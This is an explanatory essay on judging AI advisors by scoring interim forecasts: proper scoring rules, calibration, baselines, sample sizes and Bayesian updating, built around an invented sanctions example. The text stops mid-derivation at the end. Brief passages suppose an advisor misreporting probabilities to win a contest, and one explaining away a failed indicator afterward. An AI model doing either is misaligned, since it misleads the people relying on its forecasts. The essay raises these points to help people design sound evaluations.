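# Scoring AI advisors on interim forecasts before the final outcome is known

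## What an interim forecast is and what it is meant to show

Some advice cannot be judged right or wrong for a decade. A leader who adopts a sanctions policy or an energy plan on an advisor's recommendation may leave office before anyone learns whether it worked. The leader usually cannot check the advisor's reasoning either, because people mostly seek advice on questions they cannot answer themselves. Clients of human experts have always had this problem, and users of AI advisors have it too.

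Interim forecasts are a partial remedy. Along with the recommendation, the leader asks for the probabilities of events that will be settled well before the final outcome, which is the result that determines whether the strategy succeeded. A forecast's horizon is the time between making it and learning whether the event happened. A ten-year plan might come with a dozen forecasts on horizons of six months to two years. After two years the leader would have some evidence with eight years still to run, but it is hard to work out what it is evidence of.

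Carl Shulman, who researches the long-run effects of advanced AI, expects AI systems to become very good at forecasting and policy analysis. In an interview for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, published as *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI (Part 2)* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024), he asked about the people who would use their advice, "how can they know they can trust that advice in high-stakes situations?" His example is someone deciding how to regulate Google or OpenAI who consults ChatGPT and gets back a rule that favours OpenAI, which made ChatGPT. The rule might be good, but that person can't tell from the answer alone. A persuasive argument isn't much help either because, as Shulman also points out, cheap AI labour can build thorough and appealing cases for positions that once had few or no expert defenders. Unlike in engineering, where a device eventually works or doesn't,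 the best available answer in foreign affairs is often something like 70%, which people with an agenda treat as 100% or zero.

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) examined the human-only version of this problem. A novice can count how many experts agree, but Goldman shows that a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. A disciple who repeats the master regardless adds nothing. The same problem arises when someone asks another copy of the same AI model for a second opinion. A novice can also look for conflicts of interest. Goldman cites research on cancer drugs in which 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. That is a good reason to discount what a company's expert says, but it doesn't establish the right answer.

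Goldman thinks a novice's best evidence about an expert may be the expert's track record, and he explains how someone who knows nothing about the subject can use it. For example, it takes an astronomer to say now whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. For interim forecasts, the leader deliberately picks statements that take expertise to judge today but that anyone can judge next year. Goldman relies on cases where a correct answer is unlikely to be a guess, such as a doctor naming the right medicine out of tens of thousands or an engineer finding a sequence of steps that lands a craft on the moon. The important difference is that most interim forecasts concern yes-or-no events, which people often guess correctly.

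### An invented example: ten years of sanctions

Suppose an AI advisor recommends ten years of sanctions to end a country's missile programme. It puts the chance that the programme ends at 60% with sanctions and 25% without them. These are conditional forecasts, meaning probabilities of an event given a certain decision. We can test only one of them, because the leader will either impose the sanctions or not. The advisor adds four interim forecasts, all assuming the sanctions go ahead.

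| Interim forecast | Probability | Horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The country's oil revenue falls by a fifth | 80% | 12 months | Happened |
| Two neighbouring countries join the sanctions | 70% | 12 months | Happened |
| A strait that the country could close in retaliation stays open | 90% | 18 months | Happened |
| Missile tests decline in year two | 60% | 24 months | Did not happen |

The numbers are based on a simple sequence of events. The neighbours close off the smuggling routes, the oil money runs out, and the missile engineers run short of funds, while shipping continues so that the coalition can bear the cost. After two years, everything has gone to plan except the effect on the missile programme.

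### Three claims that are easy to confuse

A supporter of the policy could now claim that the premise was true, that the advisor forecasts well, or that the strategy is right. In conversation, people move from one claim to another without noticing, even though some are much better supported by the evidence than others.

The premise was that the country would lose oil income, and it did. However, a slump in the world oil price would have caused the same fall even without the sanctions.

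Forecasting well means doing well over many forecasts, and four is very few. The advisor's four probabilities add up to 3.0, so if they were all correct, three of the four events would happen on average. Three did, which is mildly reassuring. But an advisor that knew nothing about oil or missiles and gave every event a 75% chance would have had the same expected count and the same result.

The strategy is right only if sanctions raise the chance of ending the programme by enough to justify the harm they do. None of the four events is the end of the programme, and the one closest to it turned out badly for the strategy. The government may have cut pensions and left the rocket budget alone, in which case the premise is true and the advisor is decent at forecasting oil and shipping, but the policy is still failing. Or oil revenue could hold up because prices rise, so that the forecast misses,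 yet the government bargains away its missiles for fear of something worse. Even if the 60% is exactly right, the policy fails four times in ten. A leader could also accept every number the advisor gave and still refuse, because forecasting accuracy has no bearing on whether 35 percentage points are worth a decade of hardship for the population.

The story of Croesus, king of Lydia, is a classic case of treating evidence for one claim as evidence for another, and is about 2,500 years old. In *The Story of Croesus*, Peter Aicher's 2013 translation of Herodotus, Croesus wanted to know whether to attack Persia before it grew too strong. He first tested the oracles by having his envoys ask each one, a hundred days after they set out, what he was doing at that moment. He had chosen something nobody would guess, boiling a tortoise and a lamb together in a bronze kettle with a bronze lid. Delphi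 answered correctly, so Croesus sent a fortune in gold and asked about the war. He was told that if he fought the Persians he would bring down a mighty empire, and he went to war and brought down his own.

Croesus's test was rather well designed, since there were so many possible answers that luck could not explain a correct one. But it tested knowledge of what was happening in a distant kitchen that day, and he took the result as a reason to trust advice about the outcome of a war.

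### Milestones, and evidence about the forecaster

In a study of forecasts at different time horizons, written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Charles Dillon describes two ways short-range results can help answer a long-range question. One is to extrapolate from nearer events that correlate with the distant one. The other is to assume that people whose short-term probabilities match the frequency of events will also forecast well in the long term, and so use their long-range forecasts.

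As milestones, the four events matter because each should make the end of the missile programme more or less likely. Dillon observes that this partly replaces one forecasting problem with another, because someone now has to say which milestones predict the final outcome and how strongly. In the sanctions case, a drop in missile tests looks closely tied to the goal and an open strait only loosely, but that ranking is itself a judgement, quite possibly the advisor's own.

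When an interim forecast is used to judge the forecaster's skill, the event it predicts need not involve missiles. A forecast about a foreign election would work if skill carries over from one subject to the other and from one-year forecasts to ten-year ones. Dillon cites some evidence that skill carries over between subjects, but he treats how far it carries over between time horizons as an important open question.

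Dillon also thinks that some reliance on short-range skill is unavoidable. Someone who made hundreds of ten-year forecasts today would learn nothing directly from them for ten years, and if they then drew the wrong lesson, it could take another ten to find out. The forecasts would also not be independent, because a pandemic or a change in the pace of economic growth can make many of them wrong at once. Dillon expects that COVID-19 did this to forecasts made in 2015 on many subjects. Public records also contain few long-range forecasts. Of the 47,548 forecasts he extracted from PredictionBook, a website where hobbyists record predictions, only 1,369 had horizons of more than five years.

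The same shortage affects AI forecasters. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) separates questions about tomorrow's news, where AI systems can generate and check training examples in bulk, from questions one to twelve months out, where there is less data but still enough to learn which kinds of reasoning work. The essay assumes there are no known outcomes to train on beyond a year, so people would have to judge the reasoning themselves. It proposes using the middle range to learn which arguments and which ways of working with an AI system lead to accurate forecasts, then applying those lessons to longer questions in a form humans can understand. This is a more careful version of the second use because it carries over methods instead of relying entirely on a score. It still assumes that methods that work for nine-month forecasts will also work for nine-year forecasts.

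A leader who wants milestones should ask about a few events close to the causal path, whereas one who wants to assess the advisor should ask about many events that have little to do with each other. The same result can also matter much more for one purpose than for the other. If the advisor gave a 60% chance that missile tests would decline and they didn't, that is a bad sign for the strategy but very weak evidence against the advisor, because events given a 60% chance should not happen 40% of the time.

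### What makes a question resolvable

Neither use works unless people can agree on what happened. A question resolves when someone decides, under criteria written in advance, whether the event happened. The Delphic prophecy that a mighty empire would fall came with no such criteria, so it would have come true whichever side lost. The forecasting platform Metaculus, in its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, requires questions to pass what it calls the Clairvoyance Test, after the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Someone who could see the future should be able to say definitively how the question resolves. The guidelines also call for details such as the time zone and whether an amount is in nominal dollars.

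The forecast about the strait closely resembles a real one. In January 2026 the betting site Polymarket opened a question on whether Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz, which counted as closed if Iran "halts or severely restricts" shipping. Ryan Adler (2026), who leads the question-writing team at the forecasting company Good Judgment, complains in *Let Me Get This Strait* that Polymarket had not defined "severely restricts". On 1 March, during the bombing and a sudden rise in interest from traders, Polymarket defined it as a fall of at least 80% in the seven-day average of commercial transits compared with 30 days earlier, measured by the International Monetary Fund's PortWatch service and directly caused by Iran. Adler likes the data source but objects that the definition was added partway through. He also objects to the word "directly", because insurers were cancelling policies for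 ships in the region, and if that alone stopped the traffic, it is unclear whether Iran had directly caused it.

A later Polymarket question, on a permanent peace deal between the United States and Iran, had a similar problem. According to The Next Web's *Polymarket’s $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck*, the announcement referred to a permanent end to military operations, but the details published two days later described an interim agreement to reopen the strait for 60 days. The same difficulty arises when no money is at stake. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, mention that people were still arguing in 2023 over whether the uneasy truces in parts of Syria counted as a cessation of hostilities.

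Precise wording can also fail when everyone can apply the criteria but the criteria don't match what people want to know. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a question on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. The launch took place, but the question resolved as "no" because the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never came.

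By these standards, the sanctions forecasts are not yet fit to use. "Missile tests decline" leaves open whose count to use, whether a rocket that explodes on the pad is a test, and whether going from nine tests to eight is a decline. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* recommends spelling out how the question will be resolved, preferring figures that a reliable public source publishes regularly, thinking through edge cases, and naming a fallback in case the first method fails. A usable version would say which organisation's launch list to use, compare months 13 to 24 with months 1 to 12, set a minimum drop, and name a second list in case the first is discontinued. For the strait, the PortWatch threshold would have worked well on the first day.

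### Superforecasters

The usual human benchmark for forecasts of this kind comes from tournaments that IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, funded from 2011 to 2015. *Compromising improves forecasting* presents them as a revival of Croesus's method with better record-keeping. Five university groups competed on hundreds of questions, on topics such as the risk of naval clashes in the South China Sea. Mellers and colleagues explain that the winner was the group with the best Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome. Their group, the Good Judgment Project, won every year with volunteers from around the world.

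Each year the project took the most accurate 2% of its forecasters, called them superforecasters and put them together in teams. Some of each year's top 2% will have been lucky, so you would expect the group's accuracy to fall the following year. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that it did not, two years in a row, across hundreds of questions on a wide range of topics. That is decent evidence of lasting skill, but not that superforecasters are a separate kind of person. A review on the blog Slate Star Codex pointed out that any group of forecasters has a top 2%, and that nothing indicates a natural gap between these forecasters and the rest.

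The horizon matters more for a leader with a ten-year decision. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* reports that the tournament questions typically resolved within 12 months, and gives the example of whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan before April 2013. IARPA wanted near dates so that it could check the answers. A superforecaster is therefore someone with an excellent record on questions about the coming year, and only two of the sanctions advisor's four interim forecasts fall within that range.

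## How a set of resolved forecasts is scored

A useful score has to use the forecast probabilities. Counting hits treats a 90% forecast the same as a 60% one, so it couldn't distinguish the sanctions advisor from someone who gave every event 75%.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The advisor gave an 80% chance to a fall in oil revenue, which happened, so that forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The advisor gave a 40% chance to no decline in missile tests, and there was no decline, so that forecast scores −ln 0.4, or about 0.92. Lower scores are better on both measures.

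| Interim forecast | Probability | Happened? | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil revenue falls by a fifth | 80% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Two neighbours join | 70% | Yes | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Strait stays open | 90% | Yes | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Missile tests decline | 60% | No | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| **Advisor's mean** | | | 0.125 | 0.40 |
| Mean for always saying 75% | | | 0.188 | 0.56 |
| Mean for always saying 50% | | | 0.25 | 0.69 |

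Authors use different scoring conventions. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), by the mathematician Niall MacKay, puts a minus sign in front of the score so that higher is better. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023), a review of research on finding skilled forecasters, doubles the squared gap, so a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.5.

### Why honesty gives the best expected score

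A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they state what they believe. Many sensible-looking rules are not proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule that scores forecasters by the probability they put on the correct outcome, with higher being better. This rule rewards exaggeration. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, someone who honestly says 17% averages 0.72, while someone who says 5% averages 0.80.

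To see why the Brier score doesn't, suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *q* but states *p*. If the event happens, the score is (1 − *p*)², and if it doesn't, the score is *p*². The expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = p^2 - 2pq + q = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The forecaster can only change *p*, which appears only in (*p* − *q*)². That square is zero when *p* equals *q* and positive otherwise, so any dishonest forecast worsens the expected score. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026), a proposal for testing AI forecasters against betting markets, contains a one-line proof. The log score is also proper.

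The same equation holds if *q* is the event's true chance instead of the forecaster's belief. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) calls the *q*(1 − *q*) part "irreducible randomness". Each forecaster's expected score is this part plus the square of their own error. If the sanctions advisor's four probabilities were exactly right, its expected score would be 0.175, against 0.1875 for always saying 75%, an expected lead of 0.0125. The actual lead was five times as large, mostly because, by chance, the one event that did not occur was the one the advisor was least sure of.

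A proper scoring rule can stop rewarding honesty when only the best scorer wins. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*. One forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance and a rival believes 90%. If both report honestly, the first forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks is 20% likely. If she instead reports 95%, for example, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks is 80% likely. In practice, the winner of a 2017 contest to forecast American college basketball explained that he had modelled what his competitors would submit and searched for the entry most likely to win a prize. A leader who runs two AI advisors side by side and keeps the better scorer has set up the same kind of contest, though it distorts forecasts only if the advisors or their developers are trying to win.

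Rescaling a score can cause a similar problem. MacKay points out that a weather forecaster's bonus has to be proportional to the score, because a bonus for passing a threshold makes gambling worthwhile. When the Forecasting Research Institute converted Brier scores into a more readable index, a reader noticed that for a single question the index was the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, which is not strictly proper. The institute agreed and published an addendum on why this did not affect its rankings.

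### Confident errors

In practice, the two scores differ in how heavily they penalize a confident mistake. Metaculus compares forecasts of 99% and 99.9%. If the event happens, the log score is better by 0.009 at 99.9%. If it doesn't, the log score is worse by 2.3, going from 4.6 to 6.9, while the Brier penalty rises by only 0.018. A forecaster who says 100% and is wrong gets a Brier score of 1, but an infinitely bad log score. MacKay's department at York switched its football prediction contest from Brier to log scores, and some players who forecast 100% near the end finished on minus infinity.

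The choice between the Brier score and the log score matters most for rare disasters. Suppose the true chance of war is 5% and the advisor says 1%. The error adds 0.04², or 0.0016, to the expected Brier penalty, the same as calling a 54% event 50%. Few leaders would regard those two errors as equally serious. On the log score, the error about war adds about 0.041, roughly thirteen times the 0.003 added by the other error. Metaculus gives this sensitivity below 10% and above 90% as a reason for using log scores. The drawback is that one miss at 99.9% carries the same penalty as ten forecasts of 50%, so a single event can dominate a short record. The log score is probably the better choice for an advisor whose main job is to warn of unlikely catastrophes, provided there are enough questions to limit the effect of one miss.

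### Calibration, discrimination and difficulty

The Brier score has one advantage for diagnosis, which is that it splits neatly into parts. The usual split, which the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973, starts by grouping forecasts that have the same stated probability. Take *N* forecasts in all. Group *k* contains *n*ₖ of them, each with probability *p*ₖ, and a fraction *o*ₖ of the events in that group happened. The fraction that happened across all groups, the base rate, is *ō*. Then

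$$\text{Brier} = \bar{o}(1-\bar{o}) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(p_k-o_k)^2 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(o_k-\bar{o})^2.$$

The term *ō*(1 − *ō*) is the difficulty due to the base rate. It is the same for everyone who answers the same questions and is largest, at 0.25, when half the events happen. The sum with (*p*ₖ − *o*ₖ)² is calibration error, the mismatch between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. The subtracted sum is discrimination, which grows as a forecaster better separates events that are likely to happen from events that aren't.

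Three hypothetical forecasters answer the same 100 questions, 30 of which resolve yes. Two of them split the questions into the same two groups of 50. In one group 5 events happen, and in the other 25 do.

| Forecaster | Difficulty | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says 30% every time | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Says 10% for one half and 50% for the other | 0.21 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
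| Says 0% for one half and 80% for the other | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.22 |

A forecaster who always gives the base rate has perfect calibration and no discrimination, so calibration alone doesn't show that a forecaster knows anything about a particular event. The overconfident forecaster has the worst score of the three but is more useful than the one who always says 30%. A leader who noticed the pattern could read "80%" as 50% and "0%" as 10%, which would make the forecasts as good as those in the middle row. The constant 30% forecasts can't be corrected this way because they don't distinguish one event from another.

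Discrimination also seems to be where good forecasters differ most from ordinary ones. Atanasov and Himmelstein analysed 515 people from the Good Judgment Project and split each person's questions into two random halves. Discrimination on one half had a correlation of 0.57 with accuracy on the other, compared with 0.36 for calibration. Most of the forecasters were already fairly well calibrated.

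This method needs many forecasts in each group. The sanctions advisor used four different probabilities once each, so every group contains a single event and *o*ₖ is always 0 or 1. The advisor's discrimination is then 0.1875, the highest possible, and it would be the same for any four different probabilities.

### Choosing a baseline

Always saying 50% is an easy baseline to beat, because most question sets are lopsided. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes an AI system that wrote and resolved 1,499 questions, of which 29.1% resolved yes. Anyone who said 29% each time would score about 0.21 without reading the questions. In MacKay's example of a place where it rains one day in ten, always saying 10% scores 0.09, which is better than the sanctions advisor's 0.125.

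A fairer baseline is a past frequency, or a rule such as "nothing changes", that was available when the forecast was made. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues recall that the experts in Tetlock's earlier research had trouble improving on base rates for leader turnover, policy changes and economic indicators. In the sanctions case, if the strait had stayed open through decades of threats, a simple rule might have given it a 98% chance of staying open. That would score 0.0004, better than the 0.01 for the advisor's best-looking forecast, although the advisor may have had good reasons to think this time was different.

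A market price is a stricter baseline because it already includes what many informed people think. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov subtract the forecaster's Brier score from the market's on the same questions, so someone who copies the market gets zero. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which scores language models on 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions, compares a model with the base rate to see whether it adds any information, and compares two models on the questions both answered to see which is better.

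### When forecasters answer different questions

Raw average scores are misleading when advisors answer different questions, because those with easier questions look better. *An IRT forecasting model* points out that people's apparent expertise rises or falls with the events they choose to forecast. This is a concern if an AI advisor proposes its own interim forecasts. The simplest solution is to give every advisor the same list of questions.

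Where that isn't possible, researchers adjust for difficulty. One common method is to take a forecaster's score on a question, subtract the average score of everyone who answered it, and divide by the standard deviation of those scores. The Good Judgment Project instead gave anyone who skipped a question the median score of their peers on it. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong forecasters from weak ones. Atanasov and Himmelstein found that skill estimates from such a model were very stable, correlating at 0.89 between the two halves of a person's questions. But the estimates correlated at only 0.30 with standardised Brier scores, so the two seem to measure rather different things.

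ForecastBench, a running test of AI forecasters, has to compare models released many months apart. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger developed a difficulty-adjusted Brier score for it, which they describe in *How well can large language models predict the future?* For questions generated from datasets, a statistical model treats each score as the sum of a part due to the forecaster and a part due to the question, and estimates all the parts together. For questions from prediction markets, the difficulty is based on the market price. According to *The copier line*, an analysis of the benchmark's code, it is the squared error of that price on the day forecasts are due. If the market price was 90% for an event that didn't happen, the difficulty is 0.81, and a model that forecast 80% scores 0.64, which is 0.17 better than the market.

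MacKay thinks there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments with different events, but that may be too pessimistic when the tournaments share forecasters, since model A can be linked to model C through a model B that shared questions with both. The link gets weaker with each additional model in between. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4.5 had no questions in common with the superforecasters on their 2025 leaderboard, so its position relative to them depended entirely on such indirect links.

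### Forecasts that change from day to day

An advisor that follows the news will revise its forecasts, so a single question can have hundreds of them. The usual method is to carry each forecast forward until the next revision, score every day, and average the daily scores. Suppose the advisor gave a 60% chance of a decline in missile tests for the first 18 months, then 10% for the last six as launches accumulated. If tests did not decline, the daily Brier score is 0.36 for three-quarters of the period and 0.01 for the rest, which averages about 0.27.

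That average is a fair measure of how well the advisor kept the leader informed, but a poor measure of foresight, because the last six months' forecasts had much shorter horizons. A leader who wants to know how well the advisor sees two years ahead should score the original 60% forecast separately. Daily averages also reward frequent updating. Atanasov and Himmelstein found that how often people revised their forecasts was an extremely stable habit, and that frequent updaters tended to be more accurate. For humans, willingness to keep checking may be part of skill, but an AI system can easily check every hour, so a leader learns less about its judgement from how often it updates.

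Averaging scores over time can reward inaccurate forecasts on questions that can resolve early. For example, a question about whether the strait will close within 18 months can resolve yes at any time but can resolve no only at the end. Suppose there is a 20% chance of closure in the first nine months and, if the strait is still open, another 20% in the second nine, for a total of 36%. If the average covers only the time before the question resolves, the opening forecast gets full weight if the strait closes early and half weight otherwise. The opening forecast with the best expected score is then about 47%. Metaculus avoids this by keeping the remaining days in the average with a score of zero, so that each day's weight is fixed from the start.

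### How many questions it takes

Suppose that a set of events each have a true chance of 70%, and that one advisor says 70% every time while another says 60%. When an event happens, the 70% advisor's Brier score is better by 0.16 − 0.09 = 0.07. When it doesn't, that advisor's score is worse by 0.49 − 0.36 = 0.13. The average advantage is

$$0.7 \times 0.07 - 0.3 \times 0.13 = 0.01,$$

with a standard deviation of about 0.09 per question. Over *n* independent questions, the standard error of the average is 0.09 divided by the square root of *n*. For the expected gap of 0.01 to equal two standard errors, *n* has to be about 340. After 100 questions, the advisor who says 60% will be level or ahead if 65 or fewer of the events happen, which has a chance of about 16%. MacKay gets the same 16% for a forecaster who is ten points off on events with a true chance of 50%, and 2% after 400 questions.

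More generally, if one forecaster is exactly right and the other is off by *d*, the number of questions needed is 16*q*(1 − *q*)/*d*², so halving the error quadruples the number. Errors of five points on the same 70% events would take more than 1,300 questions. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* similarly claims that it takes over 1,000 hard questions to tell a good forecaster from a great one. Even 340 is a bit low, because when the expected gap equals two standard errors, the observed gap falls below that threshold about half the time. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov require an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, at a somewhat looser threshold, and assume forecasts that differ from the market by 15 points. They need about 350 questions to detect an edge of 0.02 and 1,400 to detect an edge of 0.01.

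In practice nobody knows the true chances, but MacKay gives a usable bound. If two sets of forecasts typically differ by 0.1, the standard error of the gap between their average scores is at most 0.1 divided by the square root of the number of questions. Over 100 questions, a gap above 0.02 is hard to attribute to luck. MacKay won his department's 2010 World Cup contest by 0.002 over 64 matches, ahead of a runner-up who had been submitting the bookmakers' odds, and concludes that he probably got lucky.

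The Good Judgment Project worked with far fewer questions. Atanasov and Himmelstein derive a general method from it, which is to start with thousands of forecasters, ask 100 or more questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keep the top 2%. This is consistent with the figure of 340 because thousands of volunteers include many with large errors, and an error of 20 points on 70% events takes about 84 questions to detect. The project also doesn't have to judge each person correctly, since a group that includes some lucky forecasters can still be much better than average. Choosing between two AI advisors built on similar models is harder, since their forecasts may differ by only a few points.

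A person's scores on some questions help predict their scores on others. In the Good Judgment data, standardised Brier scores on two random halves of a person's questions had a correlation of 0.74. The correlation between leaderboard ranks from one season to the next was lower, at 0.37 and 0.44 in the two pairs of seasons that Atanasov and Himmelstein cite. The season-to-season figures are a better guide to how well a record predicts later performance, because random halves come from the same period, with the same news and the same level of effort. When waiting for outcomes is impractical, researchers sometimes score people by how close their forecasts are to their peers' consensus.

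Picking a single winner is riskier than picking a group. Aldous simulated tournaments with 100 questions and 300 contestants, whose typical errors ranged evenly from zero to 30 points. In a one-on-one comparison, a contestant with errors five points smaller won about 75% of the time. Yet the overall winner was most likely to be someone around 100th in true accuracy, and the very best never won. The best forecasters all gave nearly the same correct probabilities, so their scores were nearly the same. Among the many less accurate contestants, a few had errors that happened to improve their scores. Aldous notes that his model treats errors as independent, but real forecasters who read the same evidence tend to be wrong in the same direction. The effect also weakened when he made even the best contestants less accurate. Still, someone who tests hundreds of versions of an AI advisor and keeps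 the top scorer should expect it to do somewhat worse on new questions.

### Correlated questions

All these numbers assume that the questions are independent, and interim forecasts about one strategy usually aren't. A fall in the world oil price could settle a dozen questions about revenue, budgets and the currency at once. If every pair of questions has a correlation *ρ* in the score differences between two advisors, *N* questions carry as much information about the average difference as

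$$\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 100 questions and a correlation of 0.1, that is 100/10.9, or about nine. Asking 1,000 questions would only raise it to 9.9, and no number of questions would take it past ten. To reach the equivalent of 340 independent questions, the average correlation would have to be below 0.003. Metaculus gives less weight in its tournaments to questions that are highly correlated with others, which stops one event from counting many times but can't create information that isn't there. Daily updates don't help much either, since a year of forecasts about one election still depends on one result.

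Correlation between outcomes makes a comparison of two advisors least reliable when one is more optimistic than the other about everything, because a single good or bad year for the sanctions could then decide which looks like the better forecaster. If each advisor gives the higher probability on some of the questions, a shock that makes many events happen together will help each of them on some questions and hurt it on others, and much of the effect cancels out.

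## From resolved forecasts to the recommendation and the longer forecasts

A score covers only the forecasts that have resolved. A leader two years into the sanctions wants to know whether to continue them and whether to believe the same advisor's probabilities for years three to ten. Answering either question requires going beyond the score, and the two answers rest on different assumptions.

### Updating on the sanctions

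The advisor began with a 60% chance that the missile programme would end. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, needs two more numbers for each interim event: how likely it was if the strategy is going to succeed, and how likely if it is going to fail. Suppose the first three events were equally likely either way. Missile tests decline with probability 0.8 if the strategy will succeed and 0.3 if it won't. Tests did not decline, so

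$$P(\text{success}\mid\text{no decline})=\frac{0.6\times0.2}{0.6\times0.2+0.4\times0.7}=\frac{0.12}{0.40}=0.30.$$

The chance of success has halved, although the advisor's average Brier score is still much better than that of always saying 50%. The advantage over no sanctions has fallen from 35 percentage points to 5, assuming the chance of success without sanctions is still 25%. But a government that keeps testing while its income collapses might never have given up its missiles under any policy, in which case the chances of success with and without sanctions should both be lower.

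The three successful forecasts may deserve some weight, since the whole plan depended on oil revenue. Suppose revenue falls with probability 0.9 if the strategy will succeed and 0.65 if it won't, which still gives the advisor's overall 80%. The fall then raises the chance of success from 60% to 67.5%, and the bad news about missile tests lowers it to 37% instead of 30%. If revenue had held up, that alone would have cut the chance from 60% to 30%. When an early step is likely to go well whether or not the plan works, its success is only weak evidence for the plan, though its failure can be strong evidence against it.

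The bigger problem is that 0.8 and 0.3 usually come from the advisor, and scoring the interim forecast doesn't test them. The forecast of 60% for a decline in tests is their weighted average, and 0.62 and 0.57 would give the same average. With the second pair, the absence of a decline lowers the chance of success only to 57%. The Brier penalty is 0.36 with either pair, but the leader would draw very different conclusions about whether to continue. An advisor defending its recommendation could easily claim afterward that missile tests were never much of an indicator, so it makes sense to get both conditional probabilities in writing before the event resolves.

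### Choosing informative questions

The same arithmetic can rank possible interim questions before anyone forecasts them. Let *s* be the chance of success, and let *a* and *b* be the chances of the interim event if the strategy will succeed and if it will fail. The overall chance of the event is *c* = *sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*. If the event happens, the chance of success changes by *s*(1 − *s*)(*a* − *b*)/*c*. If it doesn't, the chance changes in the opposite direction by *s*(1 − *s*)(*a* − *b*)/(1 − *c*). Squaring the two changes and weighting them by *c* and 1 − *c* gives an average squared change of

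$$\frac{s^2(1-s)^2(a-b)^2}{c(1-c)}.$$

This is also the average fall in *s*(1 − *s*), the "irreducible randomness" in the Brier score. Dividing it by *s*(1 − *s*) gives the share of the uncertainty about the final outcome that resolving the question should remove.

| Possible event | Chance if strategy will succeed | Chance if it will fail | Success if event happens | Success if not | Uncertainty removed |
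|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strait stays open | 90% | 90% | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| Oil revenue falls | 90% | 65% | 67.5% | 30% | 9% |
| Missile tests decline | 80% | 30% | 80% | 30% | 25% |
| A coup that would guarantee success | 1.7% | 0% | 100% | 59.6% | 0.7% |

The coup would settle the final outcome, but it has only a 1% chance of happening, so asking about it will probably teach the leader almost nothing. A question is useful when the event is reasonably uncertain and much more likely under one final outcome than the other.

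McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tried to produce questions like this for an extreme case, whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, asking each for a probability and then for events that were at least 10% likely and would change that probability a lot. Each interviewee usually worked through several dates, so the answers formed a branching tree of events and revised probabilities. The team turned the answers into 75 resolvable questions, picked a smaller set, and asked eight superforecasters how likely each event was and how much it would change their minds. They used logarithms instead of squares to measure the share of uncertainty each question would remove. By this measure, the question about missile tests would remove 19%.

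The comparison set was popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average. The best interview question with any resolution date, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response, would remove 6.3% of a superforecaster's uncertainty on average, against 0.28% for the best platform question. So a popular question may be barely informative about the outcome a leader cares about, and even the best questions removed only a small share of the uncertainty.

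I would not rely on the exact ratio, because the sample was only eight people and a single strong opinion moved one of the top questions up.

The two groups also disagreed about which questions would be informative. Experts worried about AI expected the absence of any safely aligned, human-level AI by 2070 to remove 15% of their uncertainty, while the superforecasters expected it to remove 0.4% of theirs. How informative a question is depends on the beliefs of the person answering, so a leader and an advisor may need different lists of questions.

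All of that study's results also depend on people's predictions of how they would change their minds. Many of the superforecasters' first answers were incoherent because they implied that an interim event and extinction together were more likely than extinction alone. McCaslin and colleagues suggest surveying the participants again once the 2030 questions resolve, to see whether they update as they expected.

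Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock recommend a habit that is easier to adopt, which is to write clusters of questions that give early signs of which of several imagined futures is emerging. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* quotes the passage. AI systems can now draft candidate questions with little effort. The system in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* kept only about a tenth of its 14,073 drafts after checking for quality, ambiguity and resolvability. It did not check whether an answer would bear on a later outcome, but a leader could add that check by asking for *a* and *b* for every draft.

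### Why an advisor's probability should not drift predictably

Before tests resolve, the advisor expects to be at 80% if they decline and 30% if they don't. It gives a decline a 60% chance, so its expected future probability is

$$0.6\times0.8+0.4\times0.3=0.6,$$

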